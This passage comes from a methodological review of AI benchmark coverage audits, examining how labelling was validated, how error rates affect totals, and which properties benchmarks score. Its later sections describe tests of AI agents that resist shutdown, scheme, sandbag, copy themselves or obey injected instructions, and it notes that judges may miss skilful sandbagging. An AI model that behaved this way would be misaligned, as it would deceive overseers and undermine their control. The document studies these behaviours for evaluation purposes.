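Gemini's instructions were to label a question with a property if the question tests it directly, if a correct answer requires it, or if it is the question's main concern. One example in the prompt, "What are the effects of racial bias in hiring?", is labeled as discriminatory bias. But a model could answer that question perfectly and still discriminate against job applicants. Gemini also didn't receive the benchmarks' scoring rules. Many of its labels therefore show what a question is about, or what kind of mistake it might reveal, rather than what the benchmark scores.

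This explains why hallucination comes out so far ahead. The prompt defines it as "generating false information", and any wrong answer to a factual question fits that description. Prandi and colleagues concede that most of MMLU's 88,648 questions in this category test hallucination only incidentally, and that the label doesn't distinguish not knowing something from making it up.

Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (74%) as testing a tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully. This is hard to defend, because these are exam questions with a correct answer, and a model's answers to them don't show whether it would use its abilities to hurt someone. Gemini also gave the hallucination label to 1,852 of the benchmark's questions and the reliability label to 1,855, so it probably gave most of them the same three labels regardless of content.

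Prandi and colleagues accepted the number without question and concluded that Humanity's Last Exam treats harmful deployment as a very high priority. They recommend its design as a template for future benchmarks. Reading 20 of the labelled questions would probably have revealed the problem. Quotations would have helped too, but the prompt limited Gemini's output to the codes.

Errors like this also affect the study's estimates for the four main risks in the Code. For each risk, Prandi and colleagues chose several properties and added up their totals. They estimated that 88.2% of the corpus covers harmful manipulation, but nearly all of that comes from the hallucination and bias labels. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, have the label for manipulation itself. A regulator who saw only the 88.2% figure might conclude that companies already test thoroughly for manipulation.

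### Why a high kappa missed the problem

Gemini's kappa of 0.82 for propensities is calculated across all nine propensities and all six benchmarks, so it could be high even if Gemini labeled one propensity badly on one benchmark. Only 30 questions in the reference sample came from Humanity's Last Exam. If the sample was typical of the corpus, Gemini gave it about 650 propensity labels, including about 22 for harmful deployment in Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini's precision for propensities was 0.85, so roughly 100 of the 650 labels were wrong, and those could include all 22 harmful deployment labels from Humanity's Last Exam.

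The 0.75 for capabilities is even less informative. By the same reasoning, Gemini assigned only about 47 capability labels in the sample, and about 34 of them were for processing several modalities. That leaves about 13 labels for the other 12 capabilities combined.

Prandi and colleagues call the modality count misleading because 34 of the 47 questions describe something visual in words and contain no image. Gemini's precision of 0.78 means that only about ten of its 47 labels can have disagreed with the human codes, so the human coders must have accepted most of the 34. Gemini seems to have reproduced a mistake the coders had already made. Comparing a model's codes with human codes can't reveal errors they share, so someone also has to check the human codes against the definitions.

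### Rare properties

A model with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly labels one in every 100 questions that don't have a property. Over 194,955 questions, that would produce about 1,950 wrong labels. The harmful deployment label may be an example, since 1,852 wrong labels would be a false-positive rate of only 0.95% across the corpus.

The false-positive rate was clearly lower for some properties, because five of them have no labels at all. But five others have fewer than 50 labels each, and a few mistakes could account for all of them. For example, a false-positive rate of 0.016% would produce all 31 labels for offensive cyber capabilities. The reference sample of 597 questions is far too small to detect a rate that low. Even if Gemini had made no false-positive errors on a property in the sample, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean nearly 1,000 wrong labels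 in the corpus.

The labels in small categories are easy to check. Five properties have between 1 and 50 labels each, for a total of 79, and one person could read all of those questions in an afternoon.

Finding what the model missed is harder. At the rates in the full results, a sample like this one would contain, on average, fewer than one question from those five categories combined. If the reference sample has no examples of a property, the model's recall for that property is unknown. The model might find every example in the corpus or none of them.

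The same applies to the zeros. Prandi and colleagues argue that their zero results would hold even with a significant margin of error. They are probably right, but the main reason to believe them is what is already known about the six benchmarks. Gemini's zeros add little evidence, because the study doesn't show that Gemini would have recognised a question about evading oversight.

Auditors can measure recall for a rare property by planting examples. For instance, they could mix 50 questions from a specialised test of self-replication into the corpus and count how many the model labels correctly. If it finds 45, its recall on such questions is about 90%. Recall on less obvious questions would probably be lower, so the planted set should include some that only hint at the property. A keyword search can also find questions that the model overlooked.

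### Correcting the totals

When auditors know a model's error rates, they can estimate how common a property really is. The formula is the one epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another word for recall. Specificity is the share of questions without the property that the model leaves unlabelled, so it equals one minus the false-positive rate.

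Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity labels 600 of 10,000 questions as testing honesty. The true share is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.9%, which is about 390 questions. The model would correctly label about 312 of these and wrongly label about 288 of the other 9,610, for a total of 600. Nearly half of its honesty labels would be wrong, even though it classifies most questions correctly.

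The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the specificity were 96%, the estimate would fall to 2.6%, and if it were 98%, it would rise to 5.1%. A reference sample of a few hundred questions is often too small to distinguish between these two specificities, so auditors should report a range of estimates.

For rare properties, the formula can give a negative share. This would happen if the same model had labelled only 2% of the questions, because a model with a specificity of 97% should wrongly label about 3% of the questions that lack the property. A negative result usually means that the estimate of specificity is wrong for this set of questions, and the auditors should go back to reading the labels by hand.

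Auditors also need separate error rates for each benchmark. Gemini's false-positive rate for harmful deployment may have been about 74% on Humanity's Last Exam and was close to zero on the other five. Applying the average rate to all six would correct far too little on Humanity's Last Exam and too much on the others. Prandi and colleagues published only overall figures, so nobody can properly correct their totals.

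### Validation in two other reviews

Anand's study of benchmarks that use a language model as a judge includes an audit of what researchers disclose when they use such benchmarks. Anand drew 320 papers from a pool of 628 and had a language model code them on points such as whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. The coding succeeded for 312. Anand instructed the model to quote its evidence or answer that the paper didn't state the information, and not to infer anything.

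A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers or its quotations. The person's codes matched the model's 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

That kappa is slightly lower than either of those in Bench-2-CoP, but it is more useful because Anand also reports results for each question. Kappa was 1.00 for whether a paper names the judge, 0.89 for whether the researchers repeated the evaluation, 0.65 for whether they report any uncertainty, and 0.45 for whether they specify the exact version of the judge. On the last question, the human coder used a looser standard and said yes for 73% of the papers, compared with 53% for the model, so Anand gives a range for that result.

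The audit also shows why a second language model can't replace a person. Anand had a model from a different family code the papers using a separately written prompt. The two models' kappa was only 0.47 on whether researchers had repeated their evaluation, and the first model's codes gave an estimate of 15%, compared with 29% for the second. Anand couldn't have told which estimate was closer without the human codes. These matched the first model's in 29 of the 30 papers, so Anand used the 15% estimate.

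Thirty papers is still a small sample. The person counted only five that reported a repeated evaluation, and the model found all five. A model with a true recall of only about 60% could plausibly do the same.

A second model is still worth using, because coding more questions with the same model doesn't remove its systematic errors. Prandi and colleagues present coding all 194,955 questions as a strength because it avoids an unrepresentative sample, but a model that misapplies a definition will do so just as often in 200,000 questions as in 2,000. The second model should come from a different company, since Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. People can then concentrate on the questions the two models coded differently, plus a random sample of those they coded the same way.

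A language model's mistakes matter less in screening because people read everything it keeps. Bean and colleagues report an F1 score of 84% for their screening model on 50 articles. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight. For example, a model would get this score if it kept ten articles, eight of them relevant, and missed one other relevant article.

Reviewers could discard the irrelevant articles that the model kept, and they removed 77 of the 522 that reached them, but they could not recover the relevant articles it rejected. If the model in the example had missed two of the nine relevant articles and kept no irrelevant ones, its F1 score would have been higher, at 88%, but it would have been a worse screen. For screening, auditors should choose the model and prompt with the highest recall that still leaves a manageable amount to read.

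## What published audits found scored and left unscored

The main product of a coverage audit is its table of final codes. The table below shows those from the Vishwarupe audit. A 2 means a benchmark explicitly measures the property, a 1 means partial or incidental coverage, and a dash stands for 0, or no coverage.

| Benchmark | D1 Specification | D2 Steerability | D3 Verification | D4 Retention | D5 Grounding | D6 Repair | D7 Personalisation | D8 Workflow |
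|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| IFEval | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Arena-Hard | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| MT-Bench | 1 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| WildBench | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Rifts | 2 | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| CURATe | 1 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
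| τ-bench | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Common Ground | 1 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| JudgeBench | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| HELM (two parts) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| RewardBench | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SafetyBench | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| **Benchmarks above zero** | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
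| **Benchmarks with a 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What the 16 benchmarks score

The verification support column contains only zeros because Vishwarupe and colleagues found no benchmark that rewards a model for helping the user check its answer, for instance by citing a source or admitting doubt. Suppose two models correctly tell a user that a contract allows early cancellation, but only one quotes the clause. A benchmark that scores correctness alone would rate them equally, although only the answer with the quote is easy for the user to check.

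Even the benchmarks designed around conversation don't score whether replies help users check the information they are given. τ-bench, for instance, scores whether an agent's replies to a customer contain the necessary information.

Only τ-bench scored above zero for process steerability, with a 1. Its agents use tools and follow company policies, so the test involves a process, but it doesn't score whether the customer can change how the agent works. A benchmark that did might have the user ask to see a plan first, or forbid a certain tool, and then check whether the agent complied. Steering matters most when a model works in several steps, and τ-bench is the only one of the 16 benchmarks that tests an agent with software tools, so the sample gave this property few chances to appear.

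TruthfulQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and JudgeBench score zero on every dimension of the rubric because it doesn't cover what they measure. This doesn't make them poor tests. The zeros matter only when someone cites one of these benchmarks as evidence of a property it doesn't measure, such as using a high TruthfulQA score to argue that a medical chatbot will ask about a patient's other drugs.

The four interactional benchmarks received nine of the ten scores of 2, and MT-Bench received the other. So the audited benchmarks do measure several aspects of interaction, but mostly through four tests that the auditors chose because they measure it.

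### How much the interactional benchmarks overlap

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the four interactional benchmarks as fragmented, meaning that each measures a different part of interaction. A simple way to test this is to divide, for each pair of benchmarks, the number of dimensions on which both have the top score of 2 by the number on which at least one does. The result, called the Jaccard index, is 1 if the two benchmarks have top scores on the same dimensions and 0 if they have none in common.

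| Pair | Dimensions where both have a 2 | Dimensions where at least one has a 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifts and CURATe | None | 4 | 0 |
| Rifts and τ-bench | None | 4 | 0 |
| Rifts and Common Ground | Grounding | 4 | 1/4 |
| CURATe and Common Ground | Retention | 4 | 1/4 |
| τ-bench and Common Ground | Retention | 4 | 1/4 |
| CURATe and τ-bench | Retention | 3 | 1/3 |

The top scores overlap slightly, because three of the four benchmarks have a 2 for retention. The description "non-overlapping" in one of the paper's captions is therefore wrong, and "largely non-overlapping" in the main text is more accurate.

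Small overlaps are also expected when each benchmark has only two or three top scores. If those scores had fallen at random among the eight dimensions, the six pairs of benchmarks would share 3.75 dimensions in total on average, and they actually share four. The overlap figures are therefore not evidence that benchmark makers have divided the subject unusually badly.

Counting partial coverage also changes the overlaps, which then range from 3/7 for Rifts and τ-bench to 5/6 for CURATe and τ-bench. The four benchmarks involve many of the same properties and differ mainly in which ones they explicitly measure.

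The remaining part of the claim is that no single benchmark has a 2 on more than three dimensions. This matters less if a developer runs all four, because together they have a top score on six of the eight dimensions, missing only steerability and verification. Vishwarupe and colleagues reasonably reply that the separate pieces "do not compose". A model might remember a user's allergy in CURATe and follow airline policy in τ-bench, yet forget the allergy while applying a policy, and neither benchmark would detect that.

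### Scoring rules and real conversations

Vishwarupe and colleagues also conclude that how a benchmark is constructed, not where its data comes from, determines what it measures. Their best example is Arena-Hard, which reuses Chatbot Arena's prompts but has a 0 for specification handling, retention and grounding, where Chatbot Arena has a 1. All three differences arise because visitors to Chatbot Arena can continue a conversation before they vote, while Arena-Hard's judge compares single answers. The practical difference is probably smaller than the codes suggest, because conversations on Chatbot Arena average only 1.3 turns.

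WildBench contains 1,024 tasks selected from over a million real conversations, and some tasks include a chat history of up to five turns. But the judge applies its checklist to one final response, and WildBench's codes add up to only 2, compared with 4 for MT-Bench, which uses 80 questions and follow-ups fixed in advance. Rifts also draws on real conversations, and its 0 for retention has a similar cause.

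This conclusion is partly built into the method. Because the coders were looking for scored properties, scoring rules were bound to decide most of the codes. The conclusion also doesn't hold for the workflow realism column, where Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena and WildBench were coded 1 because their prompts came from real users. Still, the examples are a useful warning that a developer who says a benchmark comes from real conversations has described its questions but not what earns a point.

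### Known risks and pass rates in safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that, for the most part, they test only for risks that people already know and understand.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, or templates that test for demographic bias |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which searches automatically for new jailbreaks |
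| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Tests of how a system copes with data unlike its training data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, in which several AI agents interact |

Only two benchmarks look for risks nobody foresaw, which is unsurprising because the makers of a fixed test must decide in advance what counts as failure. Yu and colleagues argue that open-ended methods can still reveal such risks, for example by having language models write new tests. Only 33 benchmarks search for new versions of a familiar problem. This gap is easier to act on because the search doesn't require anyone to predict unforeseen risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 (89%) use fixed data.

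In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Such a rate counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

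A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation comes up. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They multiply the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of use, so an unrefused one would occur about once in 91,000 requests. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93% of use, and that works out at about once in 111. The two refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. (The paper prints a frequency of about one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

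Yu and colleagues report that 72 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they don't cover. That count may be too high, because one of their examples is data contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions. A benchmark's makers might well mention contamination without saying which harms their test omits.

### Contested definitions

Auditors can't easily say whether a benchmark covers a property if people disagree about what the property is. Bean and colleagues judged 52.2% of the definitions in their review to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested. They say alignment benchmarks in particular often target contested concepts, such as harmlessness, but don't give a separate percentage for the roughly 36 alignment articles in the sample.

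Two benchmarks could reasonably be described as measuring harmlessness and still reward opposite behavior. One might give points for refusing anything that mentions a weapon, while another might take points away for refusing to explain how a museum preserves old swords. A model that refuses whenever a weapon is mentioned could do well on the first and badly on the second. An auditor with a single "harmlessness" dimension would credit both benchmarks and miss the conflict, so it would be better to have separate dimensions for refusing dangerous requests and for answering safe ones.

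Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks define the concept they measure as having several parts. They recommend scoring each part separately, because a single total can't show which part a model failed.

### Safety benchmarks for AI agents

Li and colleagues coded 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents against ten categories of risk. The table shows how many benchmarks have each risk as a main target. The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main target.

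| Risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | Agents secretly cooperate to fix prices | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | An attacker plants false information in an agent's memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent sends personal data to the wrong person | 6 |
| Prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
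| Tool misuse | An agent deletes files by mistake | 5 |
| Direct misuse | An agent carries out a fraud for its user | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | An agent breaks a rule to reach a sales target | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | A household robot creates a fire hazard | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | An early error spreads through a long plan | 0 |

The zero for robustness means that no benchmark has it as a stated focus, though seven cover it partly. Li and colleagues call an agent robust if it doesn't act on invented information, doesn't let one error cause others, and behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request.

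Many benchmarks can cover a property and still test it narrowly. All nine benchmarks on interacting agents run in artificial environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. The memory benchmarks concentrate on deliberate attacks. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its conversation history and summarises it, which can delete an instruction such as "confirm before acting" even without an attack.

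Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only whether an agent behaves unsafely, not whether it remains useful, so an agent that refused every request could score very well on many of them.

The reliability check was weak. One member of Li's team assigned all the codes, and three language models then reviewed the finished matrix of 450 cells, which included five related resources. For 99.1% of cells, none of the models suggested a change. Li's team says this probably overstates reliability, since the models could see the existing codes. Because there was no second human coder, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact order. For example, memory ranks above privacy by only one benchmark, so a single different coding decision could make them equal.

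Two benchmarks in the same category may also score different things. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection. They report that attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always succeeded on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. If that is right, a reader can infer very little from the claim that a suite "covers prompt injection".

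The 100% success rate is surprising and may be wrong, because even an agent that obeyed every hidden instruction would sometimes make a mistake in carrying it out. Li and colleagues subtracted AgentDojo's security score from 1 to get this rate, which assumes that a higher score means a more secure agent. If a higher score instead means more successful attacks, the true rate would be 0%. They defend the result on the grounds that models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's task areas. But the rankings would be just as consistent if every score were reversed, so they don't show that the score was read correctly.

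### Developers' own evaluations

Developers also run their own tests and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, compared the public evidence on ten models, using system cards, model cards, safety reports and independent evaluations. They separated the evidence into three kinds: what the model can do, how it behaves under attack, and how much its developer discloses.

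Keeping the rubrics separate mattered because when Ulurmak and Kurban compared open and closed models, the biggest difference was in the governance rubric, which covers disclosure. With a single combined safety score, an auditor might have mistaken a difference in disclosure for a difference in behaviour. With only ten models, they couldn't tell whether more capable models resist attacks better or worse. They describe the study as exploratory, and it isn't strictly a coverage audit because it compares models.

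System cards are useful to anyone who wants to audit a developer's tests. Ulurmak and Kurban treat them as good evidence of the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. The two also point out that developers use different judges, kinds of attack and numbers of attempts.

The number of attempts allowed can change what a test measures. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The measured success rate for the same model would be 1% with one attempt and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, with 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, as Ulurmak and Kurban stress, so the actual increase could be quite different. A coder who found "jailbreak resistance" in two system cards would need to record the number of attempts before treating them as the same property.

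Other studies have started from the benchmarks that developers cite. Bench-2-CoP examined mostly general benchmarks and found little in them on loss of human control. Berndt and colleagues found that few coding benchmarks clearly state what they measure. Neither study classified everything in a developer's system card.

### What recent alignment suites score

Some recent tests score behaviours that general benchmarks omit. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses 904 scenarios to test 37 behaviours in six categories.

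| Category | Scenarios | Behaviour that loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | 239 | Exploiting a user's emotions, coercive persuasion, strategic deception |
| Honesty | 217 | Sycophancy, unjustified certainty, hiding abilities |
| Scheming | 166 | Long-term sabotage, seeking power |
| Safety | 104 | Helping with dangerous activities, exposing private information |
| Corrigibility (accepting human correction) | 103 | Rejecting valid corrections, resisting shutdown |
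| Robustness | 75 | Giving in to jailbreaks, obeying a user over the system's instructions |

Most of the scenarios put the model under pressure. In one test of sycophancy, the model reviews a business plan with bad finances, and the user then mentions their experience with a startup accelerator. The model loses points if it changes its assessment because of the user's credentials. Some later turns appear only if the model has begun to give in.

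Claude Opus 4.5 judges each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 or more as a pass. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people score each of 50 conversations. The judge's score was within one point of the human average in 84% of cases. When they sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed on 70%.

The judge and the people agreed much less about the reasons for their scores. Both marked which good and bad behaviours they saw from a list supplied with each scenario. Their agreement, measured by F1 (where 1 is a perfect match), was 0.69 for good behaviours but only 0.11 for bad ones. This is a problem for a coverage audit because the judge may give a conversation a low score for something outside the written criteria. With 50 conversations for 37 behaviours, the check also can't show whether the judge is reliable on any particular behaviour.

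Some behaviours are also hard to score from a conversation. Petrova and Burden found that nearly all models did very well at avoiding sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. But a judge who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it, so the high scores could reflect either good behaviour or skilful sandbagging.

The self-preservation results are also hard to interpret. Scores on this behaviour had a slight negative relationship with models' overall alignment scores (a loading of −0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But a 5 is supposed to mean good behaviour in every scenario, so a negative relationship would mean the opposite. The relationship is so weak that it may not mean anything, but auditors should still check what a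 high score means whenever a benchmark names a dimension after a failure.

Li and colleagues describe six benchmarks that test similar behaviours in agents:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| RepliBench | Whether an agent can copy itself to other computers |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while it appears harmless |
| AgentMisalignment | Whether an agent avoids oversight, resists shutdown, hides abilities or seeks power |
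| PropensityBench | Whether an agent would use dangerous tools if it had them |
| Scheming Propensity | Whether an agent tries to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals |
| Shutdown Resistance | Whether a model interferes with a mechanism for shutting it down |

RepliBench measures an ability, while Shutdown Resistance measures a tendency. A model could be able to copy itself but never try, or it could try and fail. A rubric with a single "self-replication" dimension would not separate tests of ability from tests of tendency, so each is worth its own dimension.

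Scores for tendencies can also depend heavily on the scaffold. In Scheming Propensity, removing one tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A code of 2 is correct for such a benchmark because scheming changes the score, but the score is specific to the set-up its makers chose.

### Where the audits agree and where they can't be compared

The audits found that many benchmarks test only short exchanges. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (68%) use isolated, single-turn interactions. In the Vishwarupe audit, nine of the 16 benchmarks scored zero for retention. The two figures measure slightly different things, as Rifts shows, and neither sample was random. But the teams used different rubrics and looked for different kinds of benchmark, so their agreement is more convincing than either figure alone.

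They also agree that few safety benchmarks account for how serious a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 benchmarks (17%) have levels of harm. Li and colleagues found that only two of 40 agent benchmarks (5%) weight failures by severity. A benchmark can have levels without using them as weights, so the percentages don't show that agent benchmarks are worse.

The results on robustness aren't directly comparable. It is the only category without a dedicated benchmark in Li and colleagues' matrix, and one of the six categories in Petrova and Burden's suite. Petrova and Burden mostly use the term to mean resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks, so their 75 scenarios don't fill the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Their honesty scenarios come closer to filling the gap in verification support, because some score whether a model expresses appropriate uncertainty, which Vishwarupe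 and colleagues count as a form of that support.

SafetyBench shows how much an audit's result depends on its rubric. According to Petrova and Burden, it has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories of safety. An audit that used those categories as its dimensions would probably find very good coverage. In the Vishwarupe audit, SafetyBench received seven zeros and a doubtful 1 for workflow realism. Both results could be correct, since the first rubric would measure which safety topics a benchmark includes, while Vishwarupe's measures how a model works with its user.

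The same benchmark can seem to support opposite conclusions under different rubrics. Li and colleagues found more benchmarks on interacting agents than on any other risk, while Yu and colleagues cite harm from interacting agents as an example of a risk that testing has barely explored. A benchmark that checks whether two agents secretly fix prices would count towards the largest category in Li and colleagues' matrix. Under Yu and colleagues' scheme, it would probably count as another test of a known risk, because its makers had to think of price-fixing before they could write the test.

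## What a gap in coverage does and does not show

The codes in a coverage audit describe scoring rules. The audit doesn't collect the evidence needed to support the larger conclusions most readers want to draw, though these may be true. For instance, it can't show that nobody tests whether chatbots help users check answers, or that chatbots are bad at it.

### From 16 benchmarks to the whole field

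Vishwarupe and colleagues found no benchmark that measures verification support, first among 11 and then among 16. Their conclusion that it is "absent across the ecosystem" also covers many benchmarks they never coded.

How strongly a count of zero supports such a claim depends on how the auditors drew their sample. If a share p of all benchmarks score a property, a random sample of n benchmarks will miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a share of 24% and a sample of 11, that probability is about 5%. Auditors who find none in a random sample of 11 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that no more than 24% of the field scores the property. Finding none in 16 lowers the limit to 17%, or about 76 benchmarks in a field of 445 (the number in the Bean review). To lower it to 5%, auditors would have to code 59 randomly chosen benchmarks and find none, and to lower it to 1%,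 they would need 299.

Even these loose limits don't apply to the audit's hand-picked sample, because the formula is valid only if every benchmark was equally likely to be selected. The sample could have missed benchmarks about citations whether they made up 1% of the field or 30%.

A valid limit would require a random sample, but the claim that no benchmark scores a property is easier to test, because one counterexample refutes it.

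### Benchmarks that score verification support

Vishwarupe and colleagues count citations and expressions of uncertainty as forms of verification support, so benchmarks on those topics are the obvious place to look for it.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE three years before the audit. A system answers factual questions and has to cite passages for each statement. A second model checks whether the cited passages, taken together, support the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that pass this check. Citation precision falls when a system adds citations that don't help support the statement.

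ALCE also scores correctness, which can stay nearly the same while citation recall drops sharply. On one set of questions, ChatGPT gave 40.4% of the expected short answers when it could read five relevant passages first, and its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program attached citations afterwards, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers, but its citation recall fell to 26.7%.

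Under the audit's D3 anchor, a 2 requires a benchmark to explicitly measure whether the system supports verification by the user. ALCE has a good claim to a 2. Gao and colleagues say that citations make checking easier for users, and they chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify short passages more easily. A strict coder might object that no user takes part in the test and give ALCE a 1. But the audit didn't generally require real users for a 2. Rifts, for example, has a 2 for specification handling, although it scores a model's next turn in a recorded conversation. Either score for ALCE would contradict the claim that verification support is absent from the field.

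Other benchmarks score it too:

- Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, grade the web pages that AI systems cite on eight measures, including relevance, accuracy and freshness. This came out three months before the audit. It probably deserves a 2, since a user who wants to check a claim needs a source worth trusting.
- *ResearchQA* (2026) requires a model to back its claims about a scientific paper with quotations, and one of its metrics is the share of quotations that actually appear in the paper. This also fits a 2, because a reader can search the paper for the quoted words.
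- In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang ask models how confident they are in each answer and compute a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better. A model that is right half the time scores 0.25 if it always states 50% and 0.41 if it always states 90%. This rewards honest uncertainty, so it arguably earns a 2, though the benchmark doesn't show whether a model would mention its doubts without a request.

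*ResearchQA* and *ConfidenceBench* appeared after the audit, so they are evidence about the field today and not about an oversight by the auditors.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a legal benchmark, is a harder case. It grades answers to questions about Thai law as a bar examiner would, and separately compares the sections of law a model cites with those the verdict requires. This comparison checks only whether the model named the right sections, though a lawyer could use the citations to check the answer. Giving a model the current text of a law that has since changed lowers the main score but barely affects the citation measure. A score of 1 seems right, because a correct section number doesn't show that the section's text supports the answer.

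These counterexamples don't change the narrower finding that none of the 16 benchmarks in the audit measures verification support, so a developer who built a suite from them would have no evidence about it. The counterexamples also don't show how common specialised benchmarks are, because a search for counterexamples is even less like a random sample than the original selection was.

### From an unscored property to a failing system

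An audit that codes papers doesn't run any models. To find out whether systems fail at a property, someone has to test them.

Some of these tests exist for verification support. On one set of questions, the citations from the best systems that Gao and colleagues tried in 2023 failed to fully support the answers about half the time. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions mostly stated high confidence, and that their stated confidence did not correlate with their accuracy on scientific questions. Models trained to reason at length did slightly better. These results are direct evidence of a weakness, and that evidence would be just as strong if every benchmark in the audit had scored verification support.

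A property that no public benchmark scores may still get attention elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies already study their deployed products through usage data and experiments on users. They reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check what it tells them. That is a good answer about clicks, but it doesn't cover a company that privately pays experts to test its chatbot's citations. An audit of public benchmarks would never find that testing.

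### From a scored property to a good measurement

A benchmark can score a property and still measure it badly. If a model judges the answers, the first thing to check is how often its judgments are correct.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models as judges of citations. Their F1 scores for deciding whether a source supports the claim it is cited for ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. If the highest-scoring judge's precision and recall were about equal, about a quarter of the citations it approved would not support the claim. The test was deliberately hard, and only 18.4% of its citations supported their claims, so judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. The differences between judges were too small to show which was best.

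Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the scored behaviour helps anyone. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents, with various aids. Explanations written by a language model made them faster, but also more reliant on the answers and worse at spotting wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document also saved time, without the same drawbacks, although the full document may have been better for complicated questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar in fact-checking. When the AI assistant was right, showing people only its evidence raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, the evidence did no harm. Other forms of help, such as the assistant's own judgement, led to over-reliance.

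Disclaimers and confidence markings may do little better. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the AI poorly.

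A benchmark that awards points for explanations might reward answers that make people worse at catching mistakes. To show that it measures verification support well, its developers would need to find that people catch more errors when given high-scoring answers than when given low-scoring ones.

Tests of a model's values have a different weakness, because the model may work out which answer the grader wants. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* discusses a benchmark question about whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. Before answering, a DeepSeek model described the choice in its written reasoning as a common ethical dilemma for tourists. The newsletter argues that people mostly discuss the two options together when they want to discourage trekking, so a model can give the expected answer by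 completing a familiar pattern, even if it has no general tendency to protect animals.

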